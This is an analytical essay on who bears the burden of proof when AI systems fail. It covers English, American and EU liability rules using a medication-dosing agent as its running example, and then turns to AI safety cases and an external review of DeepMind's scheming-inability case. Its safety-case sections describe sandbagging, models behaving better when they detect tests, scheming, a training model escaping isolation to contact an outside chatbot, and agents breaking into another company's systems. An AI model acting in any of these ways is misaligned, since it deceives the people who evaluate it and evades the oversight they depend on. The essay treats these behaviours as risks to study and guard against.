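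In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested that any reform should cover material generated by software, including AI, but leave out breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. One response, Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, observes that software companies routinely refuse to guarantee their products. CrowdStrike's security software, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, came "as-is" and without a warranty. It is odd for courts to presume that software is reliable when its seller won't promise that it is. But the lack of a warranty doesn't prove that the software is unreliable, since the company may simply want to limit what it might have to pay.

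The call for evidence closed in April 2025, but reform did not follow quickly. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that early in 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The presumption was still in place on 10 March, when members of the House of Lords debated it again. They mentioned a plan to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and one complained that this would leave the presumption standing. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's view that the government had put the question in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a system's output without proper access to the system.

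The main official objection to reform is that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so requiring prosecutors to prove that every computer worked could cause long delays. Kidron replies, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that evidence used so widely cannot be allowed to stand above the law. Both points have merit, and they are easier to reconcile if the rule distinguishes between kinds of system. It makes sense to presume that a well-tested clock is right, but there is less reason to presume the same of a new accounting system or an AI agent.

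#### One agent in two courts

Suppose the medication agent also records what staff type into it, and its record shows that a nurse increased the patient's dose tenfold. She insists that she entered the correct dose. Nobody can explain the discrepancy.

If prosecutors charged her in England, the court would presume that the record was correct until she showed that the software might have been faulty. The developer's thousands of correct reruns would count against her, although they would do little to defeat a patient's claim that the agent had malfunctioned. She would have no access to the model and no way to search for a rare error. The agent's opacity would harm her, as Horizon's harmed the subpostmasters.

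An American patient suing the developer could use the malfunction doctrine to shift some of the disadvantage of having no explanation onto the developer, which would have to answer the inference of a defect or risk losing. She would still lose if the jury remained undecided. The English presumption protects the machine more strongly, even though a mistake there could do more harm, by sending the nurse to prison rather than making a developer pay damages.

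### Whether "the AI did it by itself" is a defence

A developer might accept that its agent caused the overdose but deny responsibility because the agent acted on its own. This argument has some basis in negligence law, where a defendant can sometimes escape liability if someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between its carelessness and the injury. If a burglar had broken into the flour dealer's warehouse and pushed the barrel out, the dealer would have had a good answer to Byrne's claim. The developer would be treating its agent like the burglar. But Byrne could at least have sued the burglar, whereas an American judge quoted by Casey has observed that "robots cannot be sued".

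California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The statute covers a hospital that used the system as well as the developer.

AB 316 does not move the burden of proof, however. The patient must still prove negligence or a defect and show that it caused her injury. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. The developer could argue that it tested the agent carefully and that nobody could have predicted the error. That might defeat a negligence claim, but it would be a weaker answer to a claim that the agent was defective, since a careful company can sell a defective product.

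Some scholars doubt that AI needs its own statutes. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law of injuries and contracts is ready for new technology, and that hasty legislation tends to protect established companies. AB 316 is a weak test of this view, because courts would probably have rejected the defence it bars in most product cases anyway. What a product does has always been the manufacturer's concern, whether or not somebody was operating it. The statute spares claimants the expense of arguing the point. It does not stop the developer and the hospital from blaming each other, and if neither can explain the overdose, the patient may have trouble proving her case against either.

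## The European Union's presumption for technically complex products

Since 1985, people injured by defective products in the European Union have been able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but they have had to prove the defect. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law, keeps that rule and adds several rebuttable presumptions. One of them helps people whose case is too technical for them to prove, and it is the European Union's main answer to AI failures that nobody can explain. The lawmakers deny that it reverses the burden of proof.

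A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. The numbered recitals before its articles give the lawmakers' reasons. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles but cannot apply the recitals as rules.

### Software as a product

Under the old law it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. Article 4 of the new directive settles this by listing software in its definition, and recital 13 mentions AI systems by name. Software counts whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The medication agent is therefore a product, and its developer is the manufacturer. The hospital could become a manufacturer too if it altered the agent without the developer's consent, and so heavily that the change created a new hazard. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

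To decide whether the agent was defective, a court asks how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect. The lawmakers think people may expect a great deal of products such as life-sustaining medical devices. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer gains little by having told hospitals that one order in 200,000 would be wrong. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

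Recital 30 may matter more for software than for most goods. It allows a court to treat a product as defective, without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Hospitals running the same version of the agent have identical copies, so if one patient proves the agent defective, that could help a patient at another hospital. The developer might reply that the two hospitals had configured the agent differently.

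### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can get a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. A record of the overdose and a doctor's account of the injury should be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to recital 42, this evidence includes documents the developer must create by compiling or classifying material it already has.

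A court could thus order a readable summary of every dosing error in the developer's test results, but not a mechanistic explanation that nobody has, because such an explanation is not at the developer's disposal. National laws will differ somewhat on what a developer must create. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts demand new documents compiled from existing information, while Finland's limits them to deciding how a party presents existing evidence. Neither draft seems to let a judge order a developer to do new research on its model.

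The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the developer, she may therefore find it harder to get the pump records from the hospital than the test results from the developer.

### When courts presume a defect

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, to the standard set by national law. The 1985 law had only this rule on the burden of proof. Under the new directive, a court must also presume a defect in any of three situations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

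The first is a failure to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires. The claimant does not have to show that the failure was deliberate. In *Benavides*, the American judge found Tesla negligent over the missing crash data but made it pay only the costs of the search. Under the European rule, a careless failure would apparently be enough to presume a defect, at least until the evidence turned up. This weakens a developer's incentive to withhold bad test results. But a developer that hands over everything has complied, even if none of it explains the overdose. Deleted logs are an awkward case because they are no longer at the developer's disposal.

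A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its own operation. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* says that breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, could trigger this presumption. For high-risk systems, the Act requires continuous risk management, technical documentation and the level of accuracy the developer declares. If the medication agent fell short of its declared accuracy, the patient could rely on that breach without knowing anything about the agent's internal workings.

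The last of the three situations is an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use. The lawmakers' example is a glass bottle that explodes. They consider it needlessly burdensome to make a claimant prove a defect whose existence is "undisputed". This is the patient's best route, because the agent received the correct prescription and ordered ten times the dose. The developer would certainly dispute the defect, but the presumption would be useless if a manufacturer's denial were enough to stop a malfunction from being obvious. A court would more sensibly ask whether anyone could reasonably doubt that the agent had failed.

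The patient must also show that the defect caused her injury. Under Article 10(3), a court presumes the causal link once it is established that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Serious bleeding after a large overdose of a blood thinner easily meets the second condition. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. It probably should, since the patient would otherwise have to prove a defect the court had already presumed.

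In the original medication case, then, the patient may never need the special presumption for complex products. She would need it in the variation where the agent adjusted her dose slightly every day for months while her health declined. Suppose her expert thinks the doses were too high for someone with weak kidneys, but the developer's expert calls them reasonable. No single order was absurd. The developer has disclosed everything it has, but its engineers can't say how the agent weighed her kidney results.

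### The claimant's difficulty and the developer's ignorance

Article 10(4) applies when disclosure has not solved the problem. The court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both if two conditions hold:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. The claimant shows that the point is likely.

Under Recital 48, courts should consider the complexity of the product (such as an innovative medical device), the technology (such as machine learning), the data the claimant would have to analyse, and the causal link. A causal link is complex, for example, if the claimant could prove it only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system".

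The lawmakers made the first condition fairly easy to meet. The claimant must argue, but need not prove, that her difficulties are excessive. She does not have to describe the AI system's specific characteristics or explain how they make causation harder to establish, which would require the understanding she says she lacks. The developer may contest her argument, and the court decides case by case, so the use of machine learning does not automatically satisfy the condition.

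Article 10(4) sets no condition about what the developer knows. Suppose the developer's engineers understand exactly how the agent handles kidney results, but their findings fill thousands of pages that few outside experts can follow. The patient may still face excessive difficulties. Now suppose nobody can explain the agent, but a published trial shows that it overdoses patients with weak kidneys three times as often as hospital pharmacists do. The patient can probably prove the defect in the ordinary way, so the developer's ignorance does not trigger Article 10(4).

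A developer's ignorance of how its system works does have an indirect effect, because the developer can't disclose a clear explanation that might have ended the claimant's difficulty.

The lawmakers justify the presumption by saying that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than injured people. This argument from access is much weaker once the developer has shared everything and still can't explain the doses. The presumption applies even then, so it needs another justification, such as the fairness of placing the risk on whoever sells the system.

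### How far the burden moves

According to recital 48, the presumption maintains a fair apportionment of risk "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". But Bird & Bird tell their clients that the directive's presumptions "effectively shift the burden of proof" because defendants must show that the product was not defective. Each description is right about a different stage of the case, since the claimant must persuade the court that a defect is likely before the developer has to disprove it.

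The lawmakers lowered the threshold because national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The directive gives no figure for that standard or for "likely". This example assumes a court that normally requires 90% and reads "likely" as more than 50%. It also assumes that the developer can rebut the presumption only by proving that there was no defect, not by raising a doubt. The last column shows a true reversal of the burden, in which the developer must prove with 90% probability that the agent was not defective, regardless of what the patient shows.

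| Probability of a defect, after all the evidence | Ordinary rule | Article 10(4) | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Developer wins | Developer wins | Patient wins |
| 70% | Developer wins | Patient wins | Patient wins |
| 95% | Patient wins | Patient wins | Patient wins |

The presumption changes the result only in the second row. If the evidence is too thin for the court to find a defect likely, the patient loses, as the shipowners did in the *Popi M* case. She needs evidence besides the system's opacity, just as the women at Danfoss had to show a pay gap.

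How much the presumption helps therefore depends on the country. Where courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, as in Ireland, it would add little, unless judges read "likely" as something less than probable. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties". Such wording might make the presumption easier to obtain there, but the directive generally forbids national rules stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is lawful.

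It is also unclear how hard the presumption will be to rebut. Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut any presumption but does not specify how strong the evidence must be. If a court required only enough evidence to raise a serious doubt, the developer's test records might defeat the presumption, and the patient would again have to prove that the agent was defective. If the court required proof that the agent was not defective, the developer would carry the burden of persuasion on that point.

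In either case the developer could use behavioural evidence. It might use hospital records to show that patients with weak kidneys do as well under the agent as under experienced doctors, or that this patient's decline began before the agent took over. Neither argument requires a mechanistic explanation of the agent, but a developer that had one could sometimes make a stronger case, for instance by tracing the fault and showing that it could not have affected this patient's doses.

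Blaming the hospital would help the developer less than it might in America. Under Article 13, the developer's liability to the patient stays the same if a defect in its agent and a mistake by the hospital together caused the injury. The developer could still argue that the agent had no defect and that the hospital alone caused the injury.

### The development-risk defence

Even after a court has found or presumed a defect, the developer can escape liability by proving one of the exemptions in Article 11. Makers of ordinary goods can argue that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot use that argument if the defect is due to software or updates within its control. The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) is more likely to help the developer of an unexplained system. It applies if no one could have discovered the defect given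 the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge.

Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, not what the developer itself knew. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that it employed nobody who could study the inside of its model.

Inability to explain the agent could still help both sides in the same lawsuit. The patient could obtain a presumption of defect because she can't be expected to explain the model, and the developer could then avoid paying because nobody else could have explained it either. The directive doesn't rule this out. But proving that nobody could explain the agent isn't enough for the developer's defence, which concerns whether anyone could discover the agent's "defectiveness". Article 7 defines this as a lack of expected or legally required safety. People can often discover that a product is unsafe without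 knowing the cause, as when a mechanic finds that a car's brakes fail on wet roads before anybody works out why.

#### Finding a failure by testing

Suppose the agent orders a tenfold overdose at random, once in every 200,000 orders. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent test orders is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^*n*

A test of 5,000 orders has about a 2.5% chance of revealing the fault, while a test of 600,000 has about a 95% chance. The developer could run simulated orders cheaply and automatically compare every dose with the prescription. A court could therefore find that the defect was discoverable even though nobody could explain it then or now. If the developer replied that one overdose in 200,000 orders was as safe as anyone could expect, it would be denying that the agent was defective, and it would not need the defence.

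The defence is more plausible for failures that ordinary testing would miss. The agent might go wrong only when a prescription includes a drug introduced after the agent's release. Or it might recognise tests and behave better in them than on the ward. Then even a million clean results could be misleading, and finding the defect might require tools for reading the model's internal activity, like the one Anthropic's researchers used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once a laboratory has described a technique publicly, other developers will struggle to argue that it was inaccessible. They could argue this more easily about a technique that one company keeps secret, but the directive does not define how accessible knowledge has to be.

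Developers also know that neural networks occasionally fail for reasons nobody can trace. A court might hold that a developer aware of this general danger cannot use a defence meant for undiscoverable dangers. That would remove the defence from almost every modern AI system, including those tested as thoroughly as current methods allow. The opposite view would let a developer sell a system knowing that it had hidden faults and avoid liability because it did not know which ones. Recital 32 favours the patient, since it keeps manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour that they made possible, but it concerns the assessment of defects, not this exemption. No court has yet applied the new wording.

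#### When the knowledge counts

Some cases may depend on when the fault could have been discovered. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which under recital 19 lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If courts follow the recitals, the developer of the medication agent would have to show that the fault remained undiscoverable while the agent was in use, not just at its release. At the rate interpretability changed in 2026, a defence that was sound in January might fail by December.

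The developer has the burden of persuasion throughout. If the court can't tell whether a larger test would have exposed the fault, the defence fails. The developer's ignorance of its own system therefore counts against it here, although the patient's presumption doesn't require that ignorance.

#### Countries without the defence

Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence in two ways. They may keep existing laws that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also pass new laws of this kind, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the laws serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A country could conceivably remove the defence for AI systems that treat patients. It would have to justify this to the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

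Finland is the clearest exception so far, since it has long excluded the defence and intends to continue. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some of these make exceptions. According to Reed Smith, Hungary limits the defence for medicines used as instructed, and Germany excludes products of genetic engineering. A dosing agent is software, not a medicine, so the Hungarian exception probably wouldn't cover it. If the fault in the agent really was undiscoverable, the same patient could win a claim in Finland that would fail in Germany.

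### Start date and national laws

The original text applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and kept the old rules for products sold before that date, so neither set would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. In May 2026 the European Union closed this gap by applying the new rules to any product first placed on the market, or first put into use, after 8 December 2026.

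A medication agent already in use by then stays under the 1985 law, and the patient gets none of the new presumptions. This may not last long, because under recital 40 software counts as a newly supplied product once an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it. Routine corrections would not normally count as substantial. The developer and patient may therefore argue about which version of the agent ordered the dose and how much it differed from the version on sale before the deadline.

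Many governments were late in writing the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no progress that the firm could find. Germany's parliament followed in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Because the directive does not apply directly, patients in the slower countries may have to wait for its presumptions.

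### The withdrawn directive and the split in Parliament

The Commission had planned a second law alongside this one, the *AI Liability Directive* (2024), for claims that depend on somebody's fault. It proposed the directive in September 2022 and updated it two years later. The Commission argued that the "black box" effect could make it too hard or too expensive for victims to identify who was responsible and prove it. The proposal would only ease the burden of proof, leaving national rules on fault largely unchanged. cep's *AI Liability* explains that, under the proposal, a person with a plausible claim could ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system.

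The proposal would have covered any type of victim and any type of damage. Under the product liability directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property or data used professionally. The directive gives no compensation for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. Hugging Face, for instance, could not have claimed as an injured person when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, because it is a company. The agents were also being tested at the time, and a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

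The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In 2022 it had expected the proposal to help business, because companies could predict and insure their liability more easily under common rules than under 27 national ones. It had estimated that the proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value.

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the question divided the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to reintroduce the directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold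 the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute noted that since August the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI and fine them. He also named Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law, so members of the centre-right disagree about whether the Act is sufficient.

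Van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example of a gap. If an AI product injures somebody at home, the new product rules already treat its developer like the maker of the charger, and courts must presume a defect from an obvious malfunction such as an explosion. Her case for covering tests is better, because a system that nobody has put on the market can still harm people outside a laboratory.

Kokalari's answer doesn't address that point. The AI Act can prevent some accidents and punish companies that break it, but it doesn't harmonise liability, so victims not covered by the product rules must rely on national law. In France, for example, they must prove fault, damage and a causal link, which Bird & Bird expect to be difficult with AI because of its opacity. Stanciuc recalls that Kokalari led Parliament's work on a package that postponed a core part of the AI Act. Such delays also hurt victims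 who are covered by the product rules, because a patient can't use a breach of a safety duty to have a defect presumed until that duty applies.

Opponents of a second law have a reasonable argument for waiting. When Parliament held its debate, the new product rules had not begun to apply, and nobody knew how many victims would still go without compensation once they did. Courts might be able to handle those cases with existing rules on fault. But if the opponents are wrong, people who are harmed in the meantime and can't prove who was to blame will bear the loss.

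## Safety cases: making the developer argue for safety before release

A hospital review board must decide whether the medication agent may be used on the wards before it has harmed anyone. In several industries, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer that submits one is meeting a burden of production. Whether it also carries the burden of persuasion depends on what the board must do if the safety case leaves it in doubt.

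### A safety case for the medication agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is an explanation of why those facts support the claim. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason the case may fail.

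Suppose the developer claims that, over the next year, the agent and the pump's upper dose limit will together let through fewer tenfold overdoses than the hospital's staff did. The staff's rate was four per million orders. The developer might support its claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Argument | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders about five tenfold overdoses per million orders | Five errors in a million simulated orders | The simulated prescriptions resemble the hospital's | None of the simulated prescriptions was for a child |
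| The pump blocks 90% of them | It blocked 900 of 1,000 excessive test orders | The agent's real errors will resemble the test orders | A limit set for adults may let through a tenfold overdose for a toddler |
| Both figures will hold for a year | A schedule for repeating the tests after each update | Nothing else that affects the figures will change | Nurses may switch off a limit that sounds too many alarms |

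If the first two claims are right, one overdose in ten gets past the pump, leaving 0.5 overdoses per million orders, an eighth of the staff's rate. For children, however, neither figure has any support. The developer could test the agent on children's prescriptions and ask the hospital to set the limit by body weight, or it could narrow its claim to the adult wards. It can do either without knowing how the agent arrives at a dose.

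Another possible defeater is that the agent can recognise tests, in which case more simulated orders would not help. The developer would have to compare the agent's conduct in simulation with its conduct under supervision on a real ward, or look for signs of test recognition inside the model. How much explanation a safety case needs therefore depends on which defeaters are credible.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers use them. Regulations of 1992 required them for offshore oil and gas installations, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had one set out in a standard graphical notation. British safety law generally sets a goal and leaves the company to argue that it has met the goal. The usual goal is to make risks "as low as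 reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. By that standard, a lower error rate than the staff's would not be enough for the medication agent if the hospital had left out a limit based on body weight that would have cost almost nothing.

### Four kinds of argument for frontier AI

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, ask that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer may be able to do this without being able to explain how the systems work, or the reverse. In the same year, Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of safety argument, which need very different amounts of explanation. Feakins and colleagues report that researchers at AISI have built directly on this framework.

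#### The system lacks the dangerous ability

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried, or somebody tried to make it. This argument needs the least explanation of the system, because the developer can support it by giving the system hard tasks and watching it fail. Sometimes the system's design is enough to support the claim. If the medication agent has no connection that would let it change a prescription, engineers can confirm that by inspecting its access rights, without knowing what its neurons compute.

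The test results are convincing only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, looks the same from outside as one that lacks the ability. To rule this out, a developer needs some evidence about why the model failed.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also stops working as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so its safety case can't rely on it being unable to do this.

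Developers have also had to stop arguing that a model is incapable of serious harm because their tests left them unsure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies treated their own doubt as a reason for precaution, as a rule shifting the burden of persuasion would require, but they decided for themselves which precautions were enough.

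#### Safeguards contain it

In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the system might do something dangerous but argues that other measures would prevent or limit the harm. The pump's dose limit is an example. The developer has to understand the limit, which is easy, and can treat the agent as a black box. But the developer still needs to know what kinds of error the agent makes, because the limit wouldn't stop an agent that ordered slightly too much every day.

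OpenAI relies mostly on this argument while it trains a model. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises a document the company published in November. In that document, OpenAI says research does not yet allow it to rely on a model's good intentions alone, so it depends on isolation and monitoring during training. It relies more on the model's own conduct once employees use the model in their ordinary work, and later when the public does. As more people are exposed to the model, OpenAI therefore depends more on the argument that requires more explanation of the model.

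An incident on 20 September shows that a safety case needs evidence about how fast people will act on a problem, as well as evidence that the problem will be detected. A model in training sent a message to a chatbot on the internet through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours. Because the monitoring had worked, a safety case with evidence only about detection would have looked sound. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

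Safeguards against misuse are also imperfect. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past them about half the time. Some safeguards also bring back the need to explain the model, because they depend on reading its written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is planning.

#### The system can be trusted

Here the developer concedes that the system could cause harm and that nothing would reliably stop it, but argues that the system will not do so. This argument needs by far the most explanation. Good behaviour in tests is only weak support, since a model might behave well because it believes somebody is watching.

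Wasil and colleagues describe how developers could show that they can distinguish a model that generally follows instructions from one that does so only when it detects signs of supervision. Researchers would train one model of each kind so that both give identical answers in a set of tests. The developer would then have to identify the second model by examining the internals of both. A harder version would use a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and repeat the exercise in several settings.

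In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from inside a model that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. That is no longer quite right. Anthropic's researchers have since suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which made the remaining test results more informative. This removed one reason to doubt the safety argument, but it did not establish that the model was trustworthy.

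#### A trusted adviser vouches for it

People may eventually be unable to judge an advanced system themselves, and might then rely on another AI system's assessment that it is safe. They would not need to understand the new system, but they would need good grounds for trusting the adviser, which would have to come from one of the other three arguments or from the adviser's record. This shifts the need for explanation from the new system to the adviser, which helps if the adviser is simpler or more familiar.

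A weaker judge, however, may approve work that only looks right. Wasil and colleagues describe "sandwiching" experiments that test for this. A novice trains an AI system on a task by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the system learned the task or learned to produce mistakes the novice would accept. OpenAI tried a version without people, in which a model the size of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4. A hospital that used an older dosing program to check the new agent would want similar evidence, because the program might approve errors it was too simple to detect.

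### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, and outside engineers have since examined the case in detail. The company argued in two steps for its main claim, an inability claim that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.
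2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth or sufficient situational awareness.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed the safety case, working about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team worked from public documents. The team tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write a safety case for their own product.

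Their most effective objection was to the first step, because it did not depend on any test of the model. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers cited two accidents in which a single change got past ordinary checks without anybody hiding anything. A faulty update caused the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, and in 2012 bad software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

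Knight Capital is a weaker example than it looks, because its loss fell below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage passes that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate harm, but they still count against the argument because a malicious change that looks like a careless one can get through too.

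The reviewers found more merit in the second step. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model would lack these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. The tests for situational awareness recorded whether the model changed a file or repaired a tool, so they could not distinguish a model that lacked this awareness from one that had it but did not act on it. The reviewers also pointed out that DeepMind had not used interpretability methods to check for it.

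Some gaps were unrelated to the model's opacity. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It said the case covered "internal deployment" but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search and Android. It also did not say how long the case would remain valid, although its engineers were working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack.

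None of this shows that DeepMind released a dangerous model. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard appropriate to a release decision. They praised the case for being clearer about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications, and thought its gaps were typical of the field.

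They then listed what a developer should give reviewers, including:

- the decision that the case supports, and the exact version, tools and setting that it covers;
- a log of hazards, with a target for how far to reduce each risk;
- the full design of the tests, including how the developer chose the pass marks and what it did about sandbagging;
- the known defeaters, the weakest parts of the argument and an estimate of the remaining risk;
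- the changes that would make the case invalid.

Ideally, trusted reviewers could also run the tests themselves. Otherwise they should at least get representative logs, examples of failures and evidence that the safeguards were operating. If a developer has to keep some material secret, it should say that the material exists and what part it plays in the argument.

A developer could supply nearly everything on this list without a mechanistic explanation of its model. For example, it can say which employees will use the system without knowing what the model's neurons do. Leaving that out would be much more like the Danish employer's silence about pay criteria than an honest admission of ignorance, and a regulator could fairly hold it against the developer.

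But the reviewers would not accept good paperwork and test scores as enough for the most dangerous systems. They argue that testing a black box cannot by itself justify such a high-stakes decision, partly because it cannot show that a failure is rare enough. They also want evidence that the organisation runs the same version it tested, that the model cannot tamper with its own tests, and that somebody has the authority to stop a release when commercial pressure is high.

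### Have AI safety cases drifted from established practice?

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers cannot keep the name "safety case", drop the methods, and still rely on the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Researchers point to that record to justify using safety cases for AI.

In their view, AI safety cases differ from established ones mainly by concentrating on the moment of release. An established safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made specific decisions throughout development to reduce specific dangers, and tests such as firing birds at the blades are only part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a model is safe to release because they looked for problems at the end and found none.

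Some of their other complaints concern technique. One published template gives evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but omits the argument connecting the two. An influential paper recommends that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, although Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected that method. AI safety cases also often cover only catastrophes, which one paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only once it can do that much damage.

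The complaint about the risk case is less persuasive than the others. The DeepMind review used a similar method, raising short counter-arguments against the main supports of the safety case, and found it productive. The method may still help counter a developer's optimism about AI, even though a ministry rejected it for aircraft and weapons.

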